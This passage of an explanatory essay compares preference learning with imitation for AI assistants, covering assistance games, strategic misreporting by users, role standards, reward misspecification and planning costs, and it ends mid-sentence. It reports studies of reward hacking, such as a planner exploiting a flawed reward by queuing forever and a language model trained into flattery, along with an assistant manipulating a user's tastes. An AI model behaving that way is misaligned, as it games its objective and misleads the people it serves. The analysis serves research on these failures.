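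Forcing her to choose will hide the problem. She may pick dark on some days and light on others, and the exponential model will treat the two as about equally valuable. If β is 2 and dark is then improved by an amount worth 0.5 to her, the model will predict that she picks it 73% of the time. If she still picks each about half the time, the machine will attribute the discrepancy to error.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing a person to choose between options she can't compare causes problems in assistance games. She will sometimes reverse her choice, which makes her look less rational than she is. An assistant has less reason to defer to someone whose judgement seems unreliable, so it may override her because of a flaw in its questions.

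One proposal lets people answer with a set of acceptable options instead of a single winner. The assistant then learns several utility functions, one for each competing consideration. In one example, a person rejects an option only if another scores higher on both of two hidden scales. Offered options scoring (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), she rejects the second, but if the second instead scores (9.1, 8.88), she keeps both. After 100 choices among 60 options, the program recovered the two scales well enough to reproduce her choices, though it could not identify their units.

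Benavoli and colleagues distinguish options that a person cannot compare from options that are simply too close to tell apart. A large enough improvement in one option's taste would settle a close call. If someone really cannot weigh taste against the treatment of growers, better taste alone may never settle the choice.

The richer model also makes the assistant's decision harder. It can no longer simply choose the action with the highest expected reward, as it could with one utility function. It can rule out any coffee that is worse than another on every scale, but more than one coffee may remain. It can ask her to choose, but if the cupboard is empty and she is away, it needs some other rule for deciding what to buy.

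### Several people with different interests

When people's preferences conflict, they may also try to mislead the assistant. In the two-player game, the human wants the machine to understand her because they share a payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that serves several people at once. Each person has her own reward function, and the machine maximises some combination of them, such as their sum or the reward of whoever is worst off.

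Suppose a woman shares a coffee supply with two other people, and the assistant buys whichever roast the most people choose, picking at random if there is a tie. She values a bag of dark at 0.6, medium at 0.4 and light at 0. One of the others chooses medium and the other chooses light. If she honestly chooses dark, all three roasts tie, and her expected value per bag is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.33. If she pretends to prefer medium, it wins, and she gets 0.4.

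Voting rules generally can't fully remove the temptation to misrepresent one's preferences. The philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem implies that, if people lose almost nothing by giving demonstrations, any deterministic rule that allows more than two outcomes and doesn't let one person decide will leave someone without a best strategy that is independent of what the others do. Fickinger and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for demonstrations that would mislead a machine using inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated grid with two people whose interests conflicted, one of them did better by taking a path that misrepresented her preferences.

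People have less reason to lie if they bear the consequences of the choices they demonstrate. Suppose the woman must buy and drink a bag of the roast she claims to prefer. She then loses 0.2 by pretending to like medium, and gains only about 0.07 on each bag the assistant buys afterwards, so she comes out ahead only if the assistant buys more than three bags.

Longer demonstrations give a stronger guarantee. Suppose the assistant watches her for T rounds, takes her most frequent choice as her vote and then buys one bag. To change her vote, she has to choose against her own taste in at least half the rounds, so she loses at least 0.1T. The most she could gain is 0.6, so with more than six rounds she can never gain overall by lying, however the others vote. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a long enough demonstration has this effect in any group where the value of each person's favourite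 has an upper limit and the gap between their first and second choices has a lower limit.

But the number of demonstrations has to grow with the stakes. If the assistant were going to buy a bag every week for a year, then by the same reasoning it would need more than 312 rounds of demonstrations, or more than six years at one round a week. An assistant is useful because it acts far more often than people have to show it what to do, but that is also when people gain the most from misleading it.

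An assistant serving several people can miss the best option for the group even when everyone chooses honestly. Suppose one person values dark at 0.52 and medium at 0.48, while another values light at 0.52 and medium at 0.48. If each always picks a favourite, the assistant never sees anyone choose medium, although medium is worth 0.96 to the two of them together and dark and light are worth only 0.52 each. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the assistant refuse to carry out a choice a person has already made, so that she also has to reveal her second and third choices. The full method encourages people to reveal their true rankings and limits how far the result can fall short of the highest possible total value, though the limit loosens as the number of options grows.

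### Standards for a role

The formal responses so far keep preferences as the target and model them in more detail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. On this account, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences change and depend on context. If a person wants one thing at work and another at home, or changes her mind, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be aligned with her preferences. Adding up many people's preferences is worse still, because it gives people a reason to misreport them and the total may not reflect what is good for people or acceptable to them.

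They propose that AI systems should instead follow normative standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general assistant would aim to be a *good assistant*, and a system with a narrower job would follow the standards of that job. For the shopping assistant, these standards might forbid steering the woman towards coffee that is easier to buy, or spending a housemate's money without asking. The standards would apply regardless of what the assistant believed about her taste in coffee.

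A defender of assistance games can reply that a good assistant still has to find out what its client wants. Standards can limit which actions the machine considers, and the machine can infer preferences and plan within those limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, which usually include buying coffee. People are also unlikely to write down the standards of a role completely. If Russell is right that a machine should be uncertain about an objective people can't fully specify, it should also be uncertain about those standards and learn about them from what people say and do.

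This reply works better for preferences that are merely hidden or complicated than for preferences the assistant can change. Suppose the assistant could get the woman to enjoy cheap coffee as much as she now enjoys the expensive kind. If the payoff follows her tastes as they change, the assistant has a reason to do it, because she will be just as satisfied and spend less. If the payoff depends only on her original tastes, the assistant may keep buying expensive coffee after she has sincerely changed her mind. The designer has to decide which tastes count and what kinds of influence are acceptable, and the woman's purchases before and after the change can't settle either question.

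## When learning preferences gives better decisions than imitation

Even if a person's preferences are settled, an assistant that infers them will sometimes get them wrong. Copying her behaviour avoids that risk but repeats her mistakes. Which approach leads to better decisions depends on how often the inference is right, how much harm a wrong inference does, and how well she decides on her own.

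### The break-even point

Suppose a machine infers a goal from a person's behaviour and then plans for it. Let p be the probability that the inferred goal is right. V* is the best achievable value, and W is what the person gets if the machine pursues the wrong goal. V is the value of what she does herself, which a perfect imitator also earns. The planner earns pV* + (1 − p)W on average, so it beats the imitator when

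p > (V − W) / (V* − W)

With V* = 10, W = 2 and V = 7, a correct inference gains 3 over the person's own performance and a wrong one loses 5. Preference learning therefore does better than imitation when p is above 5/8, or 0.625. The table shows how the threshold changes.

| Situation | V* | V | W | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.625 |
| The person decides badly | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.25 |
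| The person is nearly optimal | 10 | 9.5 | 2 | 0.938 |
| A wrong goal is disastrous | 10 | 7 | −100 | 0.973 |
| Nearly optimal person, disastrous wrong goal | 10 | 9.5 | −100 | 0.995 |

The formula assumes that a planner with the right goal achieves V*, but one with a poor model of the world will achieve less. If it achieves only 8 in the starting example, the threshold rises to 0.833, and if it achieves only 7, even perfect inference cannot beat copying. A real clone may also achieve more than V by averaging out a person's random slips, or less by copying her inaccurately.

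The formula also assumes that the machine acts only on its best guess. An assistant that weighs every possibility by its probability can instead copy the person whenever p is too low. If its estimate of p is correct, it never does worse on average than the imitator. But if it estimates p at 0.8 when the true value is 0.5, it will predict an average payoff of 8.4 from planning and get 6. The case for imitation therefore depends partly on doubts about whether a machine can judge how reliable its inferences are.

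### When circumstances change

V is what the person's recorded behaviour would achieve now, which may be less than it achieved when she was recorded. Suppose the price of coffee has doubled, the cupboard is empty and one week remains. If her weight on money is 1, a clone that keeps buying incurs an expected loss of 2.3, while buying nothing incurs a loss of 1.5. A planner that wrongly infers a weight of 0.5 also buys a bag, so it does no worse than the clone, and any chance of inferring the right weight makes its expected loss lower. But if her weight really is 0.5, buying is still the best choice and no planner can do better than the clone, so the price change favours the planner only if it changes what she should do.

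Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, found the same pattern in a direct comparison. They generated 100 random decision problems with 50 to 100 states each, and computed an optimal policy for each to serve as the expert. A cloning program and two inverse reinforcement learning programs learned from a single run of the expert's behaviour, 50 to 500 steps long. The researchers then changed the probabilities of the next states, but not which states each action could lead to, and measured how far each program fell short of the new optimum.

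They also measured how well the old optimal policy did in the altered problems, since perfect copying could do no better. When at most one in 50 combinations of state and action brought any reward, the inverse reinforcement learning programs beat a perfect copy once they had enough data. They needed even less data when the reward depended only on the state. But when every combination had its own random reward, the old policy remained nearly as good as before, and cloning was the better method. Piot and colleagues suggest that when rewards are this common, the best action depends little on what happens later, so a change in later events hardly matters.

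These tests isolate the effect of a changed world, because the expert made no mistakes for a planner to correct. They also favoured reward inference, because the test problems were small and the planners knew exactly how each problem worked.

Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned from demonstrations how good or bad different footsteps were. It could then plan its steps on different terrain, where copying the demonstrated steps might have been useless.

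However, a learned reward does not always carry over to new situations. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found that the standard maximum entropy methods learn rewards that fit the demonstrations too closely. In one of their examples, an agent has to learn from four demonstrations to reach the centre of a flat area. The standard method gives high rewards close to the demonstrated paths and little guidance anywhere else, so an agent that starts in a new place doesn't learn to move towards the centre.

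Their alternative adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it behaves like the expert. Because the agent explores during training, the reward also has to guide it in places the expert never visited. In simulated robot control tasks, this method succeeded more than twice as often as earlier ones in difficult new settings. The difference came from how the methods learned the reward, so an engineer can't assume that a reward function will be useful elsewhere just because it explains the demonstrations.

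In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how well imitation copes with change. A robot watched a video of a person doing a task, then attempted the task in a scene that could differ from the video's. The table gives average success rates for four models on real robots, after training that included ten demonstrations of each new task.

| Level | What differs in the robot's scene | Success rate |
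|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that affects the task | 42% |
| L1 | The objects are in different places | 42% |
| L2 | The objects look different or have different shapes | 39% |
| L3 | An object of another kind must serve the same purpose | 29% |

At L3, for example, the person in the video might fill a cup from a teapot while the robot has only a tap. The robot can no longer succeed by repeating the motion and has to work out what the motion was for. But the fall in scores from L2 to L3 is uneven across models. XSkill dropped from 56% to 29%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the fall, while another model scored 33% at both levels.

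All nine models in the study learn to imitate, so the results do not show that a robot would do better by inferring a goal and planning for it. A planner might also find an unfamiliar object hard to use. Zhou and colleagues name explicit goal inference as one promising direction.

### New abilities and a different role

A clone can't learn to use an ability its demonstrator lacked, because no recording shows it being used. Suppose the woman can visit only one shop but the assistant can compare prices at ten. This might raise V* from 10 to 15 while her own result stays at 7, which would lower the threshold from 0.625 to 0.385.

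But new abilities also let the assistant do more harm when it has the wrong goal. If W falls from 2 to −10 as V* rises to 15, the threshold becomes 0.68, higher than at the start. Giving an assistant more power therefore strengthens the case for preference learning only if the possible gains grow enough relative to the possible harm.

Imitation can allow for some differences in ability between the learner and the demonstrator. *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control*, by Chen, Monfort and Ziebart, does this by letting the engineer choose how to measure the learner's departure from the demonstrator. The learner minimises that measure, while an adversary maximises it subject to staying roughly consistent with the demonstrations. A robot with a short arm could use such a method to approximate a person's reach. But if the measure rewards only similarity, it gives a more capable robot no incentive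 to outperform the demonstrator.

Copying can be worthless when the robot's role differs from the person's, even if nothing else has changed. A robot that copies a person washing her face, for example, washes its own. Suppose copying is worth V = 0, achieving the right goal is worth 10, and pursuing a wrong one is worth W = 2. A robot that infers her goal and plans for it then does better on average than one that copies her, however small the probability p that it infers the right goal. If it might instead pour away coffee that she was still drinking, so that W is −5, planning does better only if p is more than a third.

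If the engineer has instead recorded a skilled human assistant, V is what that assistant would achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this point by comparing AssistanceZero with imitation.

### Correcting the demonstrator's mistakes

The doctor in the earlier example should treat patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, but she starts at 5% because she thinks every risk is twice as high as it is. A clone will also start at 5%. An assistant that knows about her error can infer her real priorities and start at 10%. The clone would treat a patient with a 7% risk and the assistant would not, which reduces the expected loss from 0.093 to 0.063.

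If the assistant wrongly believes that she *halves* every risk, it will conclude that she wants to treat patients with a risk above 2.5%. It will then treat someone with a 4% risk, whom she would rightly not have treated, and raise the expected loss from 0.036 to 0.096. The assistant improves on her only if its model of her mistakes is right, and it does worse than a clone if it corrects in the wrong direction.

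Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that a machine can sometimes outperform its demonstrator without a detailed model of the demonstrator's mistakes. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and how well it avoids collisions. An earlier method, by Abbeel and Ng, looks for a policy that matches the expert's average on every feature. Whatever the weights are, such a policy performs about as well as the expert, even when the expert performs poorly.

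Syed and Schapire also assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad, though not the features' weights. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the greatest advantage over the expert under the least favourable weights. It starts with equal weights, finds the best policy for them, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. It repeats this for many rounds, then chooses at random among the policies it has found.

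The guaranteed advantage is never negative. It is positive if some policy, or mixture of policies, does better than the expert on every feature, because that policy is better whatever the weights are. The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who drives fast and ignores collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
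| Apprentice that observed the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expert who tries to crash and leave the road | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Apprentice that observed the crashing expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Apprentice with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both experts' figures, including collisions. The new algorithm improved on both experts, but its apprentice did no better on these measures after watching the crashing expert than with no expert. It drove more safely because the designers had specified that collisions are bad.

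The crashing expert also shows that "better" here means better by the designers' standard. That driver was trying to hit other cars, so an apprentice that avoids them fails to serve the driver's goal. Few people would object in this case, but the result still depends on the designers' assumption about what is good. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences from behaviour always requires some normative assumption of this kind.

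If the designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can include both the feature and its negative. The guaranteed advantage is then zero, and the algorithm just mimics the expert.

### When copying is the better choice

If the demonstrator is nearly optimal and conditions stay the same, inferring her preferences can gain very little. A perfect clone would then be hard to beat, but real clones make mistakes, which matter more in some tasks than in others. Piot and colleagues also compared cloning with inverse reinforcement learning on problems that stayed the same after the demonstrations. Cloning did better with plenty of data when every combination of state and action had its own reward. When rewards depended only on the state, inverse reinforcement learning did better, even though the expert was optimal.

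The researchers' explanation is that one wrong action can lead away from the rewarding states. Cloning treats that action like any other error, whereas a planner accounts for where it leads. So a good demonstrator and stable conditions favour imitation most clearly when the clone is accurate or its mistakes do little harm.

The theoretical comparison was more favourable to cloning. The upper limit on a clone's loss depends on how often it chooses the wrong action. The limit for one of the inverse reinforcement learning methods contains a similar term, plus an error from estimating what the expert's actions lead to. However, these are only upper limits, and the experiments show that the method with the better limit can still lose more in practice.

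A poor model of the world also favours imitation, because a planner with the right goal may still misjudge what its actions will do. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating them from the expert's runs and assuming that any action the expert seldom took leads to a dead end. This discourages the planner from relying on parts of the world it knows little about, but it also rules out improvements that the expert never tried.

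### How a slightly wrong reward does harm

The hardest problem for preference learning is that a better planner can get worse results from the same flawed reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one way this happens. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She might enjoy vegetables more, or she might dislike them and eat them for her health. Her assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. An assistant that treats a means to her goal as something she wants for itself can go badly wrong.

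Their mathematical example has three states, which might represent days in the life of a woman who loves concerts. On an ordinary day her reward is 0, and there is a 1% chance that she can join a queue for tickets. A day in the queue is worth −1 and leads to a day at the concert, worth 100, after which ordinary days resume. She could also stay in the queue forever by letting other people go ahead of her. Going to every concert brings 99 points every 102 days on average, or about 0.97 a day. If she misses half her chances, she averages about 0.49 a day, and so does a perfect clone of her.

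A machine that sees a woman queuing for a concert may infer that she partly likes queuing. Because the concert is coming, she can expect about 97 points more in total when she is in the queue than on an ordinary day. Suppose the inferred reward is 97% her true reward and 3% this expected future benefit. A day in the queue then scores about 1.9 instead of −1, and the concert still scores about 100.

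A weak planner that can only choose between going to concerts and ignoring them will go to every one, and the woman will do twice as well as she does alone. A stronger planner can also choose to stay in the queue. Staying scores 1.9 a day under the inferred reward, while going to concerts averages only 1.0 because concerts are rare. The stronger planner therefore stays in the queue, and her true average falls to −1, which is worse than she does alone and worse than doing nothing.

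In this example, the failure occurs if the inferred reward includes more than about 2% of expected future benefit. Marklund and colleagues prove that an even smaller share causes it if the final goal is valuable enough and opportunities to reach it are rare enough. A clone avoids this failure because it copies her both joining the queue and leaving it for the concert.

Common methods of learning rewards can produce this confusion. They usually assume that people comparing two short pieces of behaviour consider only the rewards within each piece, but people also care about where each piece leads. If people take this into account when comparing single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward expresses only expected future benefit. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.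 With longer pieces of behaviour, the fitted reward only partly expresses expected future benefit.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Still, the theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede a real learned reward is unlikely to be such a neat mixture. A human model that includes people's expectations about the future could reduce the problem, though the researchers doubt it could separate means from ends perfectly.

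A reward can also go wrong by including something unrelated to what people want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose a language model gives plain and flattering answers equally often, and users find 80% of the plain ones and 60% of the flattering ones acceptable. If the learned reward gives equal weight to acceptability and flattery, a plain answer scores 0.4 and a flattering one 0.8. Training the model to maximise this score makes all its answers flattering, so acceptance falls from 70% to 60%.

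A flaw in a learned reward doesn't settle whether to use it. Researchers call an imperfect reward *hackable* if it ever ranks a worse policy above a better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing that a reward is hackable doesn't tell us whether the policy a machine ends up with is beneficial or catastrophic. The concert reward was hackable for both planners, yet the weaker planner did better than the woman.

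Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to very capable machines that optimise a fixed reward for outcomes. They contrast a humanoid robot that acts at random, which will probably fall over and lie there, with a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward. The second robot is dangerous because its competence might let it rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

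One analysis proves that, under certain conditions, a designer could make optimising a fixed reward for outcomes safe only by providing an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Under the same conditions, limiting the machine's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The analysis contrasts rewarding outcomes with imitation, which judges the actions themselves. But rewarding outcomes would also let a machine find a cure for cancer that no human could demonstrate. Because the analysis assumes a fixed reward, it does not directly cover an assistant that keeps revising its belief about what people want.

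## The tradeoff between decision optimality, learning speed and decision speed

A machine with a perfect model of a person's preferences may still take too long to compute what to do. Comparing imitation with preference learning only by the quality of their decisions leaves out how many observations a machine needs before it can decide well and how much computation each decision takes. Imitation usually needs more observations than preference learning but less computation per decision. Some designs combine the two but need a lot of computation beforehand.

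### A shop with 100 squares

Suppose an assistant steers a trolley for a woman in a shop whose floor is a grid of 100 squares. The state is the square the trolley is on, and there are four actions, one for each direction. The woman wants one of ten products, each on a different square.

An engineer could build this assistant in four ways. A cloned policy copies the direction she pushes the trolley from each square. An assistant that infers and plans works out which product she wants, then computes the best direction at every step. An assistant with stored plans uses the same inference but looks up the direction in one of ten tables that the engineer computed in advance. Finally, the engineer can train a neural network to imitate the planner's choice of direction, given the square and the product.

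If each observation shows her choice on a square picked uniformly at random, the average number of observations needed to see every square at least once is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

The last squares take the longest to fill. Once 99 are filled, the remaining one takes 100 more observations on average. The 519 observations cover only one product, so a clone that covered all ten would need about 5,190.

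Identifying the product is much quicker. If each of her actions rules out half the remaining candidates, it takes four observations, because three can distinguish only eight products and four can distinguish sixteen.

The clone needs 519 observations only if it learns nothing about a square from neighbouring squares. A network that recognised that she generally moves towards the coffee shelf could manage with far fewer. The assistant's estimate of four observations assumes that she never goes the wrong way. If one action in five points to the wrong half of the candidates, each observation carries only 0.28 times as much information, and the assistant needs about 12. It may need more if two products stand side by side, since the routes to them are nearly the same.

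The planner also needs a map of what each action does on each square. If it had to learn this by trial and error, it would need about 2,630 random trials to cover all 400 combinations of action and square. But it could run those trials without the woman and reuse the map for every later customer.

### What each decision costs

Each sweep of value iteration updates all 400 combinations of square and action (100 × 4), so planning for one product with 50 sweeps takes 20,000 updates. If γ is 0.9, 50 sweeps reduce the error in the starting values to about half a percent of its original size. If γ is 0.99, so that distant rewards matter more, the same accuracy takes about 524 sweeps, or roughly ten times as much computation.

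If an update takes a microsecond, the planner needs 20 milliseconds for each decision, but the drone's flight controller allows only 5. A stored policy needs just one look-up per decision. Computing all ten plans in advance takes 200,000 updates and fills 1,000 table entries. An assistant that plans from scratch at every step does the same number of updates in ten decisions.

| Design | Decision optimality | Learning speed | Decision speed |
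|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | Close to the person's own results, because it keeps her consistent mistakes | Slow, because it must see most kinds of situation: about 519 observations per product | Fast: one look-up |
| Inferred reward, planning at each decision | Best if the goal and the map are right, but a wrong goal can do worse than copying | Fast, because a few actions separate the listed goals: about 4 observations | Slow: 20,000 updates |
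| Stored plans for each goal | Equal to planning if the goal is listed and known, and the shop has not changed | About 4 observations, after 200,000 updates of preparation | Fast: one look-up |
| Network trained to imitate the planner | Slightly below the planner, and possibly much worse for unfamiliar goals | About 4 observations, after the planner has produced the training examples | Fast: one pass through the network |

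Stored plans work poorly when the assistant is unsure of the goal. If coffee and tea are equally likely and stand at opposite ends of the shop, one plan sends the assistant left and the other sends it right, though the best choice may be to wait or ask. The assistant could instead store the value of every action for every product, which would take 4,000 numbers, and average these values according to its belief. But this method assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so the assistant would never take a step just to gain information. A table that properly covered beliefs would need 9.2 million entries even with each probability rounded to the nearest tenth, because there would be 92,378 possible beliefs about ten products.

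Storing tables for every goal fails when there are too many goals to list. Suppose customers also have 20 yes-or-no preferences about the route, such as whether to avoid the fish counter. With ten products, that makes about 10.5 million possible goals. The tables would need more than a billion entries and about 58 hours of computation at a microsecond per update. Learning would still be quick in principle, since halving the possibilities 24 times would identify the goal, and planning for that one goal would still take 20,000 updates. If the preferences were matters of degree, there would be infinitely many possible goals.

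A network can do without the list because it takes a description of the goal as input and can respond similarly to similar goals. The planner can supply as many training examples as the engineer has the resources to generate, including corrections on squares that the network reaches by mistake, without trying the woman's patience. But the network also learns the planner's errors, and the engineer has to retrain it after the shop moves its shelves.

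### Are rewards simpler to learn than policies?

The difference between 4 observations and 519 comes largely from how the example is set up. The planner had to pick one of ten goals, while the cloning program had to pick one of the 4¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning a direction to every square. If the engineer told the cloning program that the right policy was the best one for some product, it would also need only about four observations. Learning a reward is therefore quicker only if the candidate rewards are simpler than the candidate policies.

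Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on those comparisons, and it usually works better. This is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the comparisons, and text that the language model generates for itself adds none.

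Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same set of reward functions and the optimisation is perfect. In practice, reward models and language models often share an architecture, so the theorem makes the puzzle harder to solve.

The researchers then trained models to summarise texts by both routes, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimisation method. For the longer route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the language model on the best and worst. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the resulting summaries to be better. A model already trained with ordinary DPO also improved when it trained on its own ranked summaries, even though the reward model had learned from the same comparisons.

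Nearly tripling the number of texts barely changed the result, so more practice did not seem to explain the improvement. The improvement also remained when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the reward model did not need a wider range of data.

Swamy and colleagues think this happens because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so training finds a simple reward first. The later stage then searches only the policies that are best for a simple reward, much as the planner in the shop searches only ten. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the language model picked out its best summaries about as well as reward models of the same size did.

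In a maze, a few examples of someone preferring a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall may be enough to learn the reward, but learning the policy directly requires evidence about the right direction in every cell.

If this explanation is correct, the advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. When the researchers reduced the task to two-word summaries, which involve almost no planning, the longer route raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced the usual judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A program that could compute this score exactly would have to know the human summary, and could then write it out. The longer route brought no improvement in this test.

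The advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy everywhere. The researchers could not confirm this experimentally, because the longer route stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead at every dataset size they tested. They take this to mean that summarisation needs far more data than they had.

These results make the simplicity argument more credible for one kind of task, but they do not settle whether inferring goals works better than copying actions. Both methods learned from people's comparisons, and neither had to infer anything from people's own behaviour. The reward models also relied on a fixed relationship between preferences and choices, an assumption Swamy and colleagues admit is unreasonable when many raters' judgements are pooled.

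A value function may be as hard to learn as a policy. If a policy chooses actions according to the exponential formula, its action values determine its probabilities and can be recovered from them up to a constant in each state, so learning one is effectively learning the other. Viano and colleagues' shopper choosing between two equally good brands is an exception, because her values do not determine her choices.

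### Judging the program on its own hardware

An engineer choosing among the four designs needs a standard that accounts for the time each one takes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian begin with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant. No machine can do this in a non-trivial environment, because choosing an action takes time.

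According to them, AI research has mostly pursued a weaker property, in which a program eventually returns the action that was right when it started computing. A chess program can have this property and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. One could instead require the best combination of computation and action for each decision, but working out which computation is worth doing also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

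Russell and Subramanian propose judging the whole program. Let M be the machine, E the environment in which it will work, and L the set of programs that M can run. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

l* = the program l in L that maximises V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected utility achieved when M runs l in E. The reason for comparing programs instead of single actions is that designers control programs. Every action has to come from some program, and demanding the best action in each case may demand something that no program can deliver.

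The flight controller has five milliseconds for each decision. Suppose a planned action is worth 10 if it arrives on time and nothing if it is late, while a stored policy's action is worth 9. The planner needs 20 milliseconds, so the stored policy is the better program. On a processor five times as fast, the planner would finish in four milliseconds and become the better one, though neither program has changed.

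By this standard, imitation can be a reasonable choice even for an engineer who cares only about results, because a copied or stored policy may be the best program available for a particular machine and task. Russell and Subramanian also suspect, but do not claim to have proved, that designs meant to find the right answer eventually may be poor starting points for programs that must perform well with limited computing resources. If so, an exact solution to an assistance game is a useful benchmark, but speeding up the method that finds it may not lead to the best practical assistant.

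An engineer can also turn slow reasoning into fast rules. Furcy (1999) summarises how Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* (1991) describes this process, called compilation. For each decision, a fully uncompiled agent combines several kinds of knowledge and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Compilation transforms some of this knowledge so that the agent reaches the same decisions faster. In the most compiled design, rules link the agent's perceptions directly to its actions.

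One compiled rule from the earlier coffee problem is to buy one bag if the cupboard is empty in the last week and the weight on money times the price is below 1.2. It takes one multiplication and one comparison and covers every weight and price, so compilation does not always need a list of goals. But like any stored rule, it becomes outdated if the household changes.

Exact rules may have complicated conditions that take up memory and time. Furcy describes Russell and Wefald's solution as letting approximate rules act as quick defaults, which more precise rules can override if there is time. The shopping assistant could buy a bag by default whenever the cupboard is empty, and do the full calculation only when the price is unusual. Russell and Wefald recommend using every degree of compilation, both for choosing actions and for deciding what to compute. AssistanceZero similarly uses a trained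 network to guide its search in assistance games.

### The cost of solving an assistance game

So far in the shop example, the assistant has only observed the woman's behaviour, but in an assistance game she is a player too. Suppose she and the assistant steer the trolley together, with four actions each. For cooperative games with private information in general, the computing time of known algorithms grows doubly exponentially. But with the imaginary coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the trolley game has only 100 × 10 = 1,000 hidden states.

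A thousand states is manageable, but the coordinator has too many choices at each step. Its rule for the woman has to specify one of four actions for each of the ten products, so there are 4¹⁰ possible rules. Each rule can be paired with any of the assistant's four actions, which gives 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million, choices.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to remove nearly all of them. Planning works backwards, so when the algorithm considers a step, it has already computed how the assistant could respond afterwards. The woman knows her own goal, so for any candidate plan of the assistant's, the algorithm can calculate her best action for each goal directly, without trying every rule. It then has to search only the assistant's four actions, and the solution is still optimal.

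The test problem was a kitchen task in which a human and a robot prepare a recipe that only the human knows. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the problem with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. Adding a third ingredient increased the new method's time to five seconds, and the standard method had not finished after two hours.

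For larger kitchens, Malik and colleagues adapted approximate methods that build a search tree by simulation. They also allowed for a human who makes mistakes, provided that the probability of each action depends on its value to her, given the robot's plan, as it does in the exponential choice model.

The extra computation improved decisions in simulation. In kitchens with three ingredients, the optimal human-robot pair always made the right recipe, while a robot that assumed the human was acting as if alone failed up to half the time. In one case, the optimal human prepared tomatoes on her first turn if she wanted soup and did nothing if she wanted a sandwich, so the robot could infer from her waiting that she wanted a sandwich.

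But this benefit depended on the human's cooperation. When the simulated human chose actions that would inform the robot, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she made random mistakes. When she acted as if alone, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if she also made mistakes. A small pilot study gave some evidence that people teach robots in this way, though Milli and Dragan's results suggest that relying on it is risky. An engineer could spend a great deal of computation optimising a robot for behaviour that its users don't show.

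### What no fast algorithm can guarantee

Better algorithms will not remove all of this difficulty. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analysed in July 2026, the human's preference can change every round. With ten possible preferences and four actions for each player, the human has 4¹⁰ policies for choosing an action and the assistant has 4⁴ for responding to it, which makes about 268 million pairs.

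This small game has only 256 assistant policies, and for each one a program can find the woman's best action for every preference, as Malik and colleagues' method does. But with 20 human actions instead of four, there would be about 1.1 trillion policies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the exponential search by using *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. Each pairing of a human action with an assistant response gives the woman another option, and an extra option is worth less when she already has many. Efficient algorithms can find good solutions to such problems without examining every combination.

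Their guarantee is for *approximate assistance regret*:

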